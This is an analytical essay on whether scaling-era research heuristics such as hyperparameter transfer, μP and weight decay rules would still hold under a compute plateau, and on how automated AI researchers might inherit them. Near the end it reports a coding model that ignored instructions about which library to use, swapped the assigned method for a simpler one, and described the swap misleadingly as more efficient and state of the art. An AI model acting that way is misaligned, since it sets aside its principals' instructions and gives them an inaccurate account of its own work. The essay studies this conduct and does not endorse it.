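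A lab can test a trick with less compute by starting both versions from the same random numbers, so that some of the noise cancels. In Xin's smallest models, the noise was about 0.0010 for a run and 0.0007 for the difference between paired runs. Detecting a trick that saves 1 percent of compute would take about 42 separate runs, but only about 8 pairs. Labs can also screen ideas on small models, which in this example use a thousandth of the compute per run. But then they have to know whether a gain on a small model holds at the target scale.

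Testing many ideas also produces many false discoveries. Suppose automated researchers test 1,000 tricks, of which 20 lower the loss by σ and the rest do nothing. With the sample sizes above, they would find about 16 of the 20, along with about 25 useless tricks that looked helpful by chance. More than half of the apparent successes would be false, so the lab would have to retest them all.

### Results that accumulate, and gains that may not

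A fixed target scale would make small effects easier to detect, because experiments from earlier years would still be at full size and their results could be combined. Four comparisons of the same trick, with 16 runs on each side, could each miss an effect of half a standard deviation, but together they would have enough runs to detect it.

The lab could also reuse its baseline runs. With a large stock of full-size ones, testing a trick with an effect of σ would take only about 8 new runs instead of 32. This works only while the data, the code and the rest of the method stay the same. Once the lab adopts a trick, it needs new baseline runs that include that trick before it can test the next one.

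Gains measured separately against an old baseline may not add up when the changes are combined, as ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed for parts of the Transformer. The same can happen with optimizers. A public benchmark cited in the Hyperball paper by Wen and colleagues measures how many training steps a small model needs to reach a fixed loss. AdamW needed 5,625 steps (in a single run), Adam with Hyperball needed 4,875, and Muon with weight decay needed 3,325. If Hyperball had saved the same share of steps with Muon, the total would have fallen to about 2,880, but Muon with Hyperball also needed 3,325. Hyperball did improve Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, so a combination that fails in one setting may work in another.

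Checking for such overlaps takes even more compute than checking single tricks. To find out whether one trick changes the value of another, a lab has to compare four versions of its method: with neither, with each alone, and with both. Detecting a change as large as σ takes about 32 runs of each version, or 128 in total, which is more than the example lab's compute for a year. Ten tricks form 45 pairs. A lab that only wants a better model could instead test all ten together against its current method. That takes two versions and far fewer runs, but the lab wouldn't know which of the ten, if any, were useless or even harmful.

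## Would hyperparameter transfer still be good advice?

The third scaling-era rule is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning a small model and using its settings for the large one. Labs rely on it because tuning a model at full size takes even more compute than testing a trick. A compute plateau wouldn't by itself make this bad advice, since tuning at full size usually takes more compute than it saves. The greater risk is that labs would respond to a plateau by training differently but keep settings that nobody had checked under the new conditions.

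### How μP carries settings to a wider model

The best-known method is the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting settings to a network's width, which is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Many developers of open models use a version of it. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists signs that some companies use it too. For instance, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites one of the main papers on it.

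The rules follow from how a neuron adds up its inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the sum over C inputs grows only as √C. μP gives the starting weights a variance proportional to 1/C, which keeps the sum about the same size at any width. Training changes the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add up instead of canceling. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the neuron's output changes in proportion to η · C. To keep that change the same size at any width, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/C.

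Suppose a lab wants to train a model of width 4,096 (the numbers are illustrative). It would proceed as follows:

1. Train a narrow version, of width 256, at about ten learning rates, and keep the one with the lowest loss, say 0.02.
2. Divide the target width by the narrow width, which gives a ratio of 16.
3. For the matrices inside the network, divide both the learning rate and the variance of the starting weights by 16. The learning rate becomes 0.00125.
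4. Leave the learning rate unchanged for the layer that turns tokens into numbers and for the output layer, but scale down the output layer's results by 16.
5. Train the wide model once.

The inner matrices grow with the square of the width, so a run of the narrow model on the same text takes about 1/256 as much compute as a full run. All ten narrow runs take about 4 percent as much.

μP in its original form covers only width, and longer training runs need lower learning rates. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, corrects for this with a cube-root rule:

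η*(T) = η*(T₀) · (T/T₀)^(−1/3)

where η* is the best learning rate, T is the number of training steps and T₀ is the number used in the tuning runs. A run eight times as long gets half the learning rate. Apte first checked the transfer across width with AdamW. A learning rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for models of width 128, 256 and 512, each trained for 5,000 steps. The cube-root rule then held at width 256 for runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps.

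Apte used these two rules to set a learning rate of 0.0048 for a model of width 1,024 trained for 376,000 steps with Muon. That run was almost 19 times longer than the longest one in the checks, and it used a different optimizer. The model trained well, but settings that are good enough for training can still be unreliable for comparing methods, and the paper also uses such runs to compare two versions of Muon. The new version, which weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls, reached the same loss in 29 percent fewer steps. Both versions used the same transferred settings, so part of the gain could come from those settings suiting the new version better, as happened in Xin's much smaller experiments with a similar change.

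### Weight decay does much of the work

A lab that follows μP exactly can still get poor transfer, because transfer depends heavily on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By default, PyTorch's AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. When μP divides η by 16, it also makes the shrinking 16 times weaker. Independent weight decay avoids this by multiplying λ by 16, which leaves ηλ unchanged.

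Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-type models of different widths, up to 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens. Learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the default kind. To explain this, they looked at the size of each update relative to the weights. Updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. From then on,

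‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ∝ √(ηλ)

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of a weight matrix and ‖ΔW‖ the size of one update. With the default weight decay, the relative updates of a model 16 times as wide end up a quarter as large as those of the narrow one. With independent weight decay they end up equal.

μP's theory calls for the smaller updates, because it assumes that changes to the weights go on adding up in a wide network. In the experiments, this assumption held only briefly at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues trace the failure partly to batch size. Each of their batches contained about a million tokens, far more than the network's width, so the effect of an update on any one token came mostly from the other tokens in the batch.

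For most of the run, independent weight decay cancels the scaling that μP prescribes. μP's remaining effect is a gentler start, in which the wide model's relative updates begin at a sixteenth of their normal size and gradually catch up. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes get the same benefit without μP by adding an exponential warm-up to the learning rate, although this needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warm-up didn't work.

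The best rule for weight decay is still unsettled. Kosson's version raises weight decay as models get wider, whereas Qiu's group, in the optimizer study described earlier, found that it should fall. The two groups used different recipes, so a lab can't safely combine one group's learning-rate rule with the other's weight-decay rule.

### Fitting a formula to the best learning rates

Instead of deriving the adjustment from theory, researchers can measure it. They find the best learning rate for several small models and short runs, and fit a scaling law such as

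log η* = a · log D + b · log N + c

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and a, b and c are constants. They then extend the fitted law to the target scale.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this approach with μP on mixture-of-experts models. To fit their formula, they trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, using seven candidate learning rates, and extrapolated the losses to 500 billion tokens. The best learning rate, η*, is proportional to N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35) in their formula, so doubling the model size lowers it by 14 percent and doubling the amount of text lowers it by 22 percent. The exponent on D is close to the −1/3 in Apte's rule. For μP, they tuned a model of 2 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens and transferred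 its settings.

They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted learning rate did better than μP at both sizes. After a final phase on high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 42.2 percent with μP. On a similar Chinese exam, it scored 42.8 percent, against 40.6 percent with μP.

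This is the largest direct comparison of the two methods described here, but it may not have been fair to μP. The paper describes changing weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, while Kosson's result implies that it should rise as the learning rate falls. If Zhou's group did what the paper describes, its μP models were probably at a disadvantage. The group also didn't try other learning rates on the 12-billion-parameter model, so the fitted one may be far from the best. If the group tried all seven learning rates at every size, the search took roughly nine-tenths as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run.

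Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures have removed one of the problems μP was meant to solve. In older designs, some of the network's internal values grow out of control as the model gets wider. This growth didn't occur when the researchers normalized the values inside the attention mechanism, but it returned when they left the normalization out.

A fitted formula can also err consistently in one direction. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens, trying ten learning rates for each model. The best learning rate fell as models and runs got larger, but by less than a straight line on a logarithmic plot predicts. A lab that extrapolates such a line from small runs will therefore tend to choose a learning rate that is too low.

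Their explanation again involves weight decay. The weights take longer to reach their balanced size at a low learning rate, and a somewhat higher rate shortens this early phase. The irregularity largely disappears when researchers extrapolate the effective learning rate, which measures how far each step rotates the weights, ignoring changes in their overall size.

Yang and colleagues predicted the best setting for training their largest model on 100 billion tokens from either shorter runs of the same model or full-length runs of smaller models. The table shows how much extra compute the final run would need to make up for prediction errors.

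| Compute for tuning, as a share of a full-size sweep | Learning rate, from shorter runs | Learning rate, from smaller models | Effective learning rate, from shorter runs | Effective learning rate, from smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | – | 1.2% | – |
| 21% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The best method, which extrapolates the effective learning rate from shorter runs, reportedly wastes about 2 percent of training compute. Using the ordinary learning rate instead takes far more tuning to do as well. These figures come from a single, fairly small target model with a fixed batch size, so the waste in a run of 10^24 FLOP could be quite different.

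### When the best setting moves with width

Transfer is useful only if the best setting for a small model is close to the best one for a large model. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, work out how close it has to be. Let n be the width of the network. Suppose that the loss approaches its value for an infinitely wide network as n^(−α), and the best setting approaches its own limit as n^(−β). Near the optimum, the loss curve is shaped like a bowl, so a small error in the setting raises the loss by roughly the square of the error. A setting tuned at width n therefore costs a very wide network about n^(−2β) in loss. For a large enough budget, transfer beats direct tuning if

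β > α/2

This condition doesn't depend on whether compute is growing. A lab benefits from transfer whether its budget is fixed or rises every year, because it can tune hyperparameters on small models and use most of its compute on a wide one.

The advantage of transfer grows with the number of settings being tuned. In one of their experiments, α was about 0.52. If α has that value and the best settings converge quickly enough, their formulas imply that transfer with a hundredfold larger budget would shrink the gap from an infinitely wide network to about 30 percent of its original size. Direct tuning would shrink it to 35 percent for one setting and 42 percent for three.

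That experiment trained a small Llama-type model with Adam, and the learning rate found at width 128 was still essentially the best at width 2,048. With Muon, the best learning rate changed with width, and the transferred one was noticeably worse in wide models. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because Muon spreads learning over many directions. With Adam, about 60 directions in each layer account for most of the improvement and behave almost identically at every width, so they largely determine the best learning rate. With Muon, this holds for only about 10 directions. The learning rate transferred much better with a related optimizer that equalizes a limited number of directions. When they trained a GPT-2 model with Muon on web text, the best learning rate also changed with width, but the loss varied so little with the learning rate that the transferred one did almost as well.

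They also found cases where small models are a poor guide to the best learning rate for larger ones. In one artificial task, the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192. On an image-recognition test, as the network got wider, the best learning rate stayed stable for the easiest quarter of the images but fell for the hardest 5 percent. If language models behave similarly, a learning rate that minimizes average loss may not suit a lab that mostly cares about hard problems.

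### Would tuning at full size pay off?

At a plateau, a lab could tune at the target scale and reuse the result for years. Suppose transferred settings waste 2 percent of compute, in the sense that each run needs 2 percent more than it would with the best settings. The lab could find the best settings with a sweep of ten full-size runs. Each later run would then save 0.02 of a run, so the sweep would pay for itself after

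10 / 0.02 = 500 later runs

If the waste were 20 percent, it would take 50. (One of the ten runs also yields a usable model, which reduces these figures to 450 and 45.)

The lab in the earlier examples has enough compute for at most 100 full-size runs a year. Even if it did only those runs, it would need five years to recover the compute spent on removing a 2 percent waste. If the waste were 20 percent, the lab would recover that compute in six months at the same pace, but a lab that trains only two production models a year would need 25 years.

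While compute is growing, labs have even less time to use the results of sweeps like these. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run becomes ten times bigger in about 17 months, and the lab has to extrapolate again. On a plateau, the results stay useful because the largest run stops growing. That makes full-size tuning more attractive, but 500 runs at one scale is still far more than most labs would do.

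The measurements by Yang and colleagues lead to a similar answer. Tuning on short runs took 13 percent of the compute of a ten-run sweep, or 1.3 full runs. A full sweep would take the compute of 8.7 more full runs. If the lab extrapolates the effective learning rate, the full sweep would remove a waste of only 1.2 percent per run, and the lab would need about 720 later runs to recover the extra compute. If it extrapolates the ordinary learning rate, the waste is 17 percent and the lab would need about 51 later runs. But it could remove most of that waste by switching to the effective learning rate, without a full-size sweep.

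This calculation counts only compute. If the largest run were capped, a lab at the cap couldn't make up for a 2 percent waste by training slightly longer, as a lab below it could. If chips kept getting cheaper, after five years the lab could do 370 full-size runs a year, and a ten-run sweep would take less than 3 percent of its compute. It might then reasonably tune at full size to get the best model the rules allow, though the improvement would be small. If loss scales as compute to the power of −0.05, removing a 2 percent waste lowers the reducible loss by about 0.1 percent, and removing a 20 percent waste lowers it by about 0.9 percent.

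The lab might not even be able to find the better setting. In Yang's experiments, a waste of 1.2 percent corresponded to a loss difference of only 0.0005. In the small SOAP comparison described earlier, the losses had a spread of 0.006 to 0.009. Fitting a smooth curve through all ten runs would help, but noise could still easily hide a difference this small.

If total research compute were flat, full-size sweeps would still take compute from other experiments, so hyperparameter transfer would remain good advice for much the same reason as today.

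### Old settings under new conditions

A lab that could no longer train larger models would look for other ways to improve its models, and many of these methods would change which hyperparameters work best.

If compute stopped growing, labs might train smaller models for longer. Apte calculates that GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three recent open models, were trained on about 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter, far above Chinchilla's 20. One likely reason is that smaller models need less compute to run, and that saving would matter even more if total compute were flat.

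Suppose a lab moved from 20 to 600 tokens per parameter without changing the compute per run. Its model would be about 5.5 times smaller and would train on 5.5 times as much text. If width and depth shrank in proportion, μP would raise the learning rate of the inner matrices by a factor of 1.76, and the cube-root rule would cancel that change by lowering it by the same factor. The formula from Zhou and colleagues would instead lower the learning rate by about 20 percent. Judging by Yang's measurements, an error of that size wastes only a few percent of compute. But neither formula covers how weight decay should change.

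Repeated data could require a much larger correction. The 2025 paper *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, studied training with limited text and unlimited compute. It found that the best weight decay was 30 times larger than standard practice, because a model otherwise overfits the repeated text. A lab that tuned weight decay on fresh text and then began to repeat its data could therefore have it set 30 times too low.

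The lab would probably have to tune the learning rate η and weight decay λ together, because by Kosson's formula, making λ 30 times larger while keeping η the same makes the relative updates about 5.5 times larger once the weights have settled. A plateau wouldn't necessarily force labs to repeat data, since a fixed amount of compute doesn't use up more text each year. But some might still repeat it, for example to train longer on a small set of excellent documents.

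A lab at a compute cap would probably also make its models sparser by adding experts, since a mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters without using more compute per token. The μP rules that Apte lists for such models assume that the total number of experts and the number active per token stay fixed. Apte cites experiments that suggest hyperparameters also transfer across different numbers of experts, but a lab that went far beyond the tested range would need to check this.

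A new optimizer can lose its benefit if the lab keeps the scaling rule it used for the old one. In tests by Qiu's group, Muon lost most of its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters when scaled with a rule that suits AdamW. A lab that made this mistake would need at least 27 percent more compute for the same result, and it might conclude that Muon doesn't work at scale.

Labs already train for longer, add experts and switch to Muon while compute is still growing. But they also keep increasing the size of their runs, which gives them a regular reason to revisit their settings. At a plateau, a team could assume that its old settings were still good because its target scale hadn't changed.

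Checking whether old settings still work takes far less compute than a full sweep. Suppose a lab has changed its optimizer and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the old settings now waste 20 percent of every run. Two test runs, one with a higher learning rate and one with a lower one, each using a tenth of a full run's compute, take 0.2 of a full run in total. If they reliably reveal the problem and how to fix it, the expected saving is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 of a full run on each later run, so the lab recovers the compute used for the check after four later runs. If the noise is large, the lab would need more test runs, but even with five times as many, it would recover the compute after 20 later runs.

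### Tuning evidence from production runs

If compute plateaued, a lab would also get some tuning evidence without running extra experiments. Its successive production models would all train at about the same scale, so each would show how one combination of settings performs at that scale.

The lab could make these runs more informative by varying the learning rate. It could train one model at the usual rate, the next at 20 percent above it and a third at 20 percent below, then fit a parabola to the three losses to estimate the best rate. By Yang's figures, each departure from the usual rate would waste at most a few percent if that rate were already close to the best.

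A single run can also provide evidence about several training lengths. Many labs now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. As Zhou and colleagues explain, a lab can start lowering it at any point. The lab could therefore save copies of the model along the way and finish each one separately, without repeating the earlier training.

But a lab usually changes its data and architecture between production models too, and those changes can easily affect loss more than a poor learning rate does. In Yang's experiments, even a waste of 17 percent raised the loss by less than 0.007. To notice a difference that small, the lab would have to either keep the rest of its recipe fixed between production runs, giving up other improvements, or run separate, controlled tests on smaller models.

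## How might AI systems inherit these rules, and do they show it?

An automated AI researcher might keep old settings under new conditions, as a human team might, and make the other errors described so far, because of how its developers trained it or set it to work. It could learn the scaling-era rules from its training text, from training on citations and published results, or from rewards for short experiments. Its workflow, which determines what it may try and which changes it keeps, could also push it toward or away from the rules. Researchers have mostly studied these four channels for other reasons, so conclusions about the scaling-era rules are largely inference.

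### Text that leaves out the premise

Sutton tied his advice to the falling cost of computation, but writers can repeat the advice without that condition. If most papers and posts that mention the bitter lesson do this, a language model's training data will contain the advice far more often than the condition. Mohri's paper on data filtering could have the same effect if people repeat its title more often than its estimate of 10^30 FLOP.

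Training text may also contain little about why ideas fail. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They found that the model was often overconfident in existing methods, which didn't surprise them because mathematical papers rarely discuss why a more obvious strategy doesn't work. Machine learning may have a similar gap. If few papers report the amount of compute at which a trick stopped helping, a model could learn that tricks fail at scale without learning at what scale, which it would need to give good advice under a compute plateau.

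It is hard to predict which papers a model absorbs best. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) scored how well 17 models remembered 549 papers. The correlation between a paper's score and its citation count was only about 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.44. So the models tended to remember the same papers, but not simply the most cited ones.

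Models from different companies also seem to share preferences. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose which real papers to cite, with signs of prestige hidden and a strict limit on the number of citations. Models from different companies favored the same papers, and the preference depended on the title and abstract. The study found no such shared preference among human experts who saw the same papers. Mixing several models still left more than half of the excess concentration in citations. The test covered a single topic and didn't measure whether the favored papers described scalable methods. But if the result holds more widely, a lab that asked three companies' models whether to drop a trick would get fewer than three independent opinions.

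### Training on citations and published results

Developers can also train a model to judge research, and the labels they use determine what it rates as good. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) based its labels on citations. The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million preprints from before 2025. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one was cited much more than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

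Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above the 81.6 percent of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. An answer counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the two papers swapped places. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the judge scored 83.1 percent. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned stable values of the research community. But compute was still growing quickly in 2025, so the result doesn't show how well those values would hold up if growth stopped.

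Their own definition of impact leaves room for this problem. They define the impact of a paper p as

I(p) = Σ E[c_t(p)]

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year t, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over all future years. The expected number of citations depends on the paper and its "temporal context". The growth of compute is plausibly part of that context for a machine-learning paper, since a method that improves with compute will find more users when compute is growing.

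The labels favor scalable methods more when the citations are counted later. Suppose two papers had introduced the invented methods from earlier, the scalable S and the trick T, at the same time, and that each year 100 citations go to whichever method does better in the largest runs. At fivefold yearly growth, T is ahead for 3.2 years and collects 320 citations. S then takes another 3.2 years to match that total. A label based on citations would therefore favor T after two years and S after ten. If compute had never grown, the label would favor T no matter when the citations were counted.

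Real citations don't follow performance this closely. Many researchers who cite papers work at universities with little compute, and they may prefer methods that help in small runs. So a model trained on citation labels could learn this preference or the opposite one, and only analyzing the pairs would show which.

One example from Tong and colleagues resembles scaling-era reasoning. The judge had to compare a general reinforcement learning algorithm with a method for producing synthetic training instructions. It chose the algorithm, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms last longer in a field where data pipelines change frequently. Its choice matched the citation counts. But its argument was about how soon methods go out of date, not about compute.

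A judge's preferences can spread to the ideas that another model proposes. Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and suggests a follow-up. The judge compared the suggestions for each paper in pairs, and each suggestion was rewarded according to its share of wins. After training, a 30-billion-parameter thinker's ideas beat the original model's 81.5 percent of the time. With an untrained judge the figure was 73.0 percent, so the citation labels account for only part of the gain. Three other language models decided which ideas were better, and nobody carried out the ideas. If those models shared a bias with the judge, the evaluation wouldn't have revealed it.

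Other researchers use experimental results as labels. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, leading models of early 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing. Whatever rules of thumb they had absorbed from text didn't help them pick the better idea, though today's models may do better.

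*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter models on a similar task, with labels from public leaderboards. For each pair of ideas, the data contain a research goal, two descriptions and the scores that determine the winner. If the descriptions leave out compute, gains from a larger run can be wrongly attributed to the idea. Suppose one lab publishes a result with trick T, and a year later another lab publishes one with S, using five times as much compute. T's reducible loss is 0.950 and S's is 0.908, so the leaderboard ranks S first, although T is better at equal compute. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer whatever researchers ran at the largest scale. If compute stopped growing, later results would no longer have the advantage of larger runs.

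Other labels relate less directly to compute. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples brought models closer to both expert judgments and citation indicators. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses data that include journal rankings. These labels favor work that experts and editors valued at the time, and in machine learning that may include work that agreed with the rules of thumb then in use.

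### Rewards for short experiments

A developer can skip human judgment and reward a model for ideas that work when tested. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) recommends using experimental results this way, or training predictors to stand in for them because carrying out ideas takes so much labor and compute. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system that turns ideas into code and tests them on GPUs. They applied it to pretraining and post-training, and used the results to reward the model that proposed the ideas. The average idea got better, but the best ones didn't, because the model converged on simple ideas.

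The reward itself may explain part of this. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes such a setup, the reward for a pretraining idea is one divided by the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), and an idea whose code fails gets 0. In an invented example, the current method has a loss of 3.00 and a good trick lowers it to 2.95. The trick raises the reward from 0.333 to 0.339, a gain of less than 0.006, while a failure loses the whole 0.333. If the trick were even 1.7 percentage points more likely to fail than the current method, its expected reward would be lower. With these numbers, the reward favors ideas that are almost certain to run.

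This preference for simple ideas differs from the scaling-era preference for simple methods that scale. A reward from short experiments favors changes that are easy to code, such as a new activation function or a different learning rate. Many of these are the kind of small trick that scaling-era researchers distrust. The reward also doesn't measure how an idea would do in a larger run, so it doesn't teach a model to prefer S over T if S does worse in the short experiment.

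### The workflow around the model

The rules for running and accepting experiments can make an agent cautious even if its training didn't. The most detailed evidence comes from *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), in which one AI agent worked on a research problem for about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas using 2,400 GPU-hours, and proposed each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the result by itself. Humans wrote the instructions and intervened a few times, mostly to change the task or the tools.

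The agent's task was to improve an unusual image classifier. A vision Transformer normally compares different locations in an image, but this one could compare only channels, the features that the network computes. Safdar and Saadeldin chose it partly so that the agent couldn't fall back on familiar recipes. The agent started with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 categories, then moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and finally to ImageNet.

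After each experiment, the agent kept the change if it beat the best version so far and otherwise reverted it. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this commit-or-discard rule amounts to greedy hill climbing. The agent couldn't develop several designs side by side or combine two ideas that had failed separately. They attribute most of the agent's preference for small changes to this workflow.

Safdar and Saadeldin's main evidence is that the share of ideas that changed the code, rather than just a setting, rose from 5 to 76 percent when the agent gained access to research papers. But the humans also authorized code changes and encouraged new mechanisms at the same point. The rise shows that the agent responded to its instructions and tools, but it's unclear which change mattered most. They call their division of blame between workflow and model a hypothesis, since they didn't run the same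 agent under a different rule.

A commit-or-discard rule works against the scaling-era preference for scalable methods. It keeps whichever method performs best at the current scale, so it would reject a more scalable method every time until there was enough compute for that method to pull ahead. If compute stopped growing, that would usually be the right choice, as long as the experiments ran at the target scale and noise didn't decide the outcome.

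Several of the agent's improvements may not be real, because it mostly ran each experiment once and the differences were often within noise. The first change it kept, an extra processing layer, produced 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points it gained on CIFAR-10, and most of the other gains were tiny. In the first phase, 9 of the 15 changes it kept raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which is about the sampling error for an accuracy of 95 percent on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. One of them raised it by 0.01 points, or a single image.

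Similar models can behave quite differently in a different workflow. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) studied Station, an environment in which several agents choose their own research directions and publish papers for each other. They added a supervisor that keeps agents on a proposed direction for a minimum time, and regular prompts to reconsider whether the direction is worthwhile. They gave the agents research questions from recent conference papers, without the findings, and counted how many findings the agents rediscovered.

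On a question about planning in game-playing agents, Station recovered 75.8 percent of the findings with both additions and 57.9 percent without them. AI Scientist-v2, which used the same three models one at a time, recovered only 6 to 19 percent with the same amount of experiment time. Du and Chung worried about a streetlight effect, in which agents choose questions because they are easy to study. Their additions seem to have reduced it, since agents changed direction less often. If compute stopped growing, though, a supervisor that made agents stick with an idea could also keep them working on one that would work only at a scale the lab can't reach.

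### Familiar papers and old settings

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute some of the agent's habits to the model itself. When the agent searched the literature, it kept returning to a small set of familiar, well-cited papers and rarely used newer or less cited ones. After a bold idea failed, it proposed safe ones for several rounds, even when the instructions allowed another bold attempt.

It also ignored several directions listed in the instructions. Without further prompting, it never proposed combining several models, training on gradually harder material, distilling a larger model, or using some of the alternatives to ordinary attention that need less compute. It tried versions of those alternatives only after the humans included them in a short list of examples. The neglected directions have no obvious shared relation to scale. Attention that needs less compute could help a method scale,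 while combining several models is closer to a trick. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the neglect to the agent's tendency to propose ideas close to the last one that had worked.

The agent's reuse of settings looks more like a scaling-era habit. When it moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it kept settings it had tuned on the smaller problem, and three of them turned out to be wrong. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

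| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | Removing it: +0.68 | Adding a mild form: +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (making the training labels less certain) | Removing it: +0.13 | Adding it: +0.30 |
| Drop path (randomly skipping parts of the network) | Removing it: +0.46 | Removing it: −0.60 |

Model size and dataset changed together, so these reversals can't be attributed to scale. Safdar and Saadeldin think Mixup and label smoothing helped on CIFAR-100 because that dataset has more categories, and that only the drop-path result is due to model size. The effects of label smoothing are also smaller than the sampling error on both datasets.

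The agent transferred its hyperparameters without using the formula. If compute stopped growing, a lab might change its data or architecture while keeping its runs the same size, and an agent with the same habit could do harm by reusing old settings. It is less clear whether the habit comes from the model. Safdar and Saadeldin write that the agent rechecked its settings only after a human told it to retune them, but their summary of its behavior lists re-exploring settings after a change of scale among the model's own good tendencies.

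The agent could also give up a standard assumption when its results contradicted it. Splitting attention into several parallel "heads" usually helps in ordinary Transformers, but when the agent tried it, accuracy fell by 1.13 points the first time and by 0.36 the second. It went back to a single head, explaining that the split left each head with too little information to compare channels. Although the agent tested the split before rejecting it, it may have been repeating something from its training data, because an earlier design of this kind also uses a single head, according to Safdar and Saadeldin. They say they can't tell whether the agent's rediscoveries are real insight.

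If that behavior is typical, a scaling-era rule would do more damage by stopping an agent from trying an idea than by distorting how it reads the results. The agent corrected its view of attention heads because it ran the experiment, but it never tried distillation, so it had no results that could correct that omission.

### Other agents that settled early

Trehan and Chopra saw a cruder form of the same bias toward familiar things. They set up six agents to take machine-learning projects from idea to paper, and three of their four attempts failed. The coding model, either Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, kept choosing popular tools from its training data over the ones it had been told to use. In one project, it was told to search for the latest version of a library but installed an old one without searching. When an error occurred, it often attributed the error to the newer library and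 went back to the familiar version.

It also replaced difficult methods with simpler ones. One project combined a learned model of an environment with a differentiable form of tree search. When training was running into time limits with only 1 percent of its steps complete, the coding model switched to a plain actor-critic method, a standard kind of reinforcement learning. It described the replacement as more efficient and in line with the latest research. The switch was meant to get the code to finish, though a reader could mistake it for an application of the rule "prefer simple methods that scale". Both coding models date from 2025, and newer ones may do this less.

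More recent agents still committed too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the language model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data differ from a model's training data. The people who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions.

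The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but ended it after 5. It got some positive results with the first of three methods and never went back to the others. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets that were too weak to settle anything. They had started with their boldest ideas, so dropping ideas this early left them with the weakest. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, with similar results.

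The agents made nearly the opposite of a scaling-era mistake. They were quick to abandon ambitious methods after a small test, whereas a researcher who expects good ideas to need scale would be slow to do so. If compute stopped growing, these agents might give up on methods that work at the target scale because the methods do poorly in a quick trial.

The largest study of this kind measured how far AI-generated ideas stray from existing work. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, using five models and five ways of organizing the agents. For each idea, they gave the agents five related papers and asked for something novel. They represented every idea and paper as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers in the same area. Their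 average distance from the starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those starting papers.

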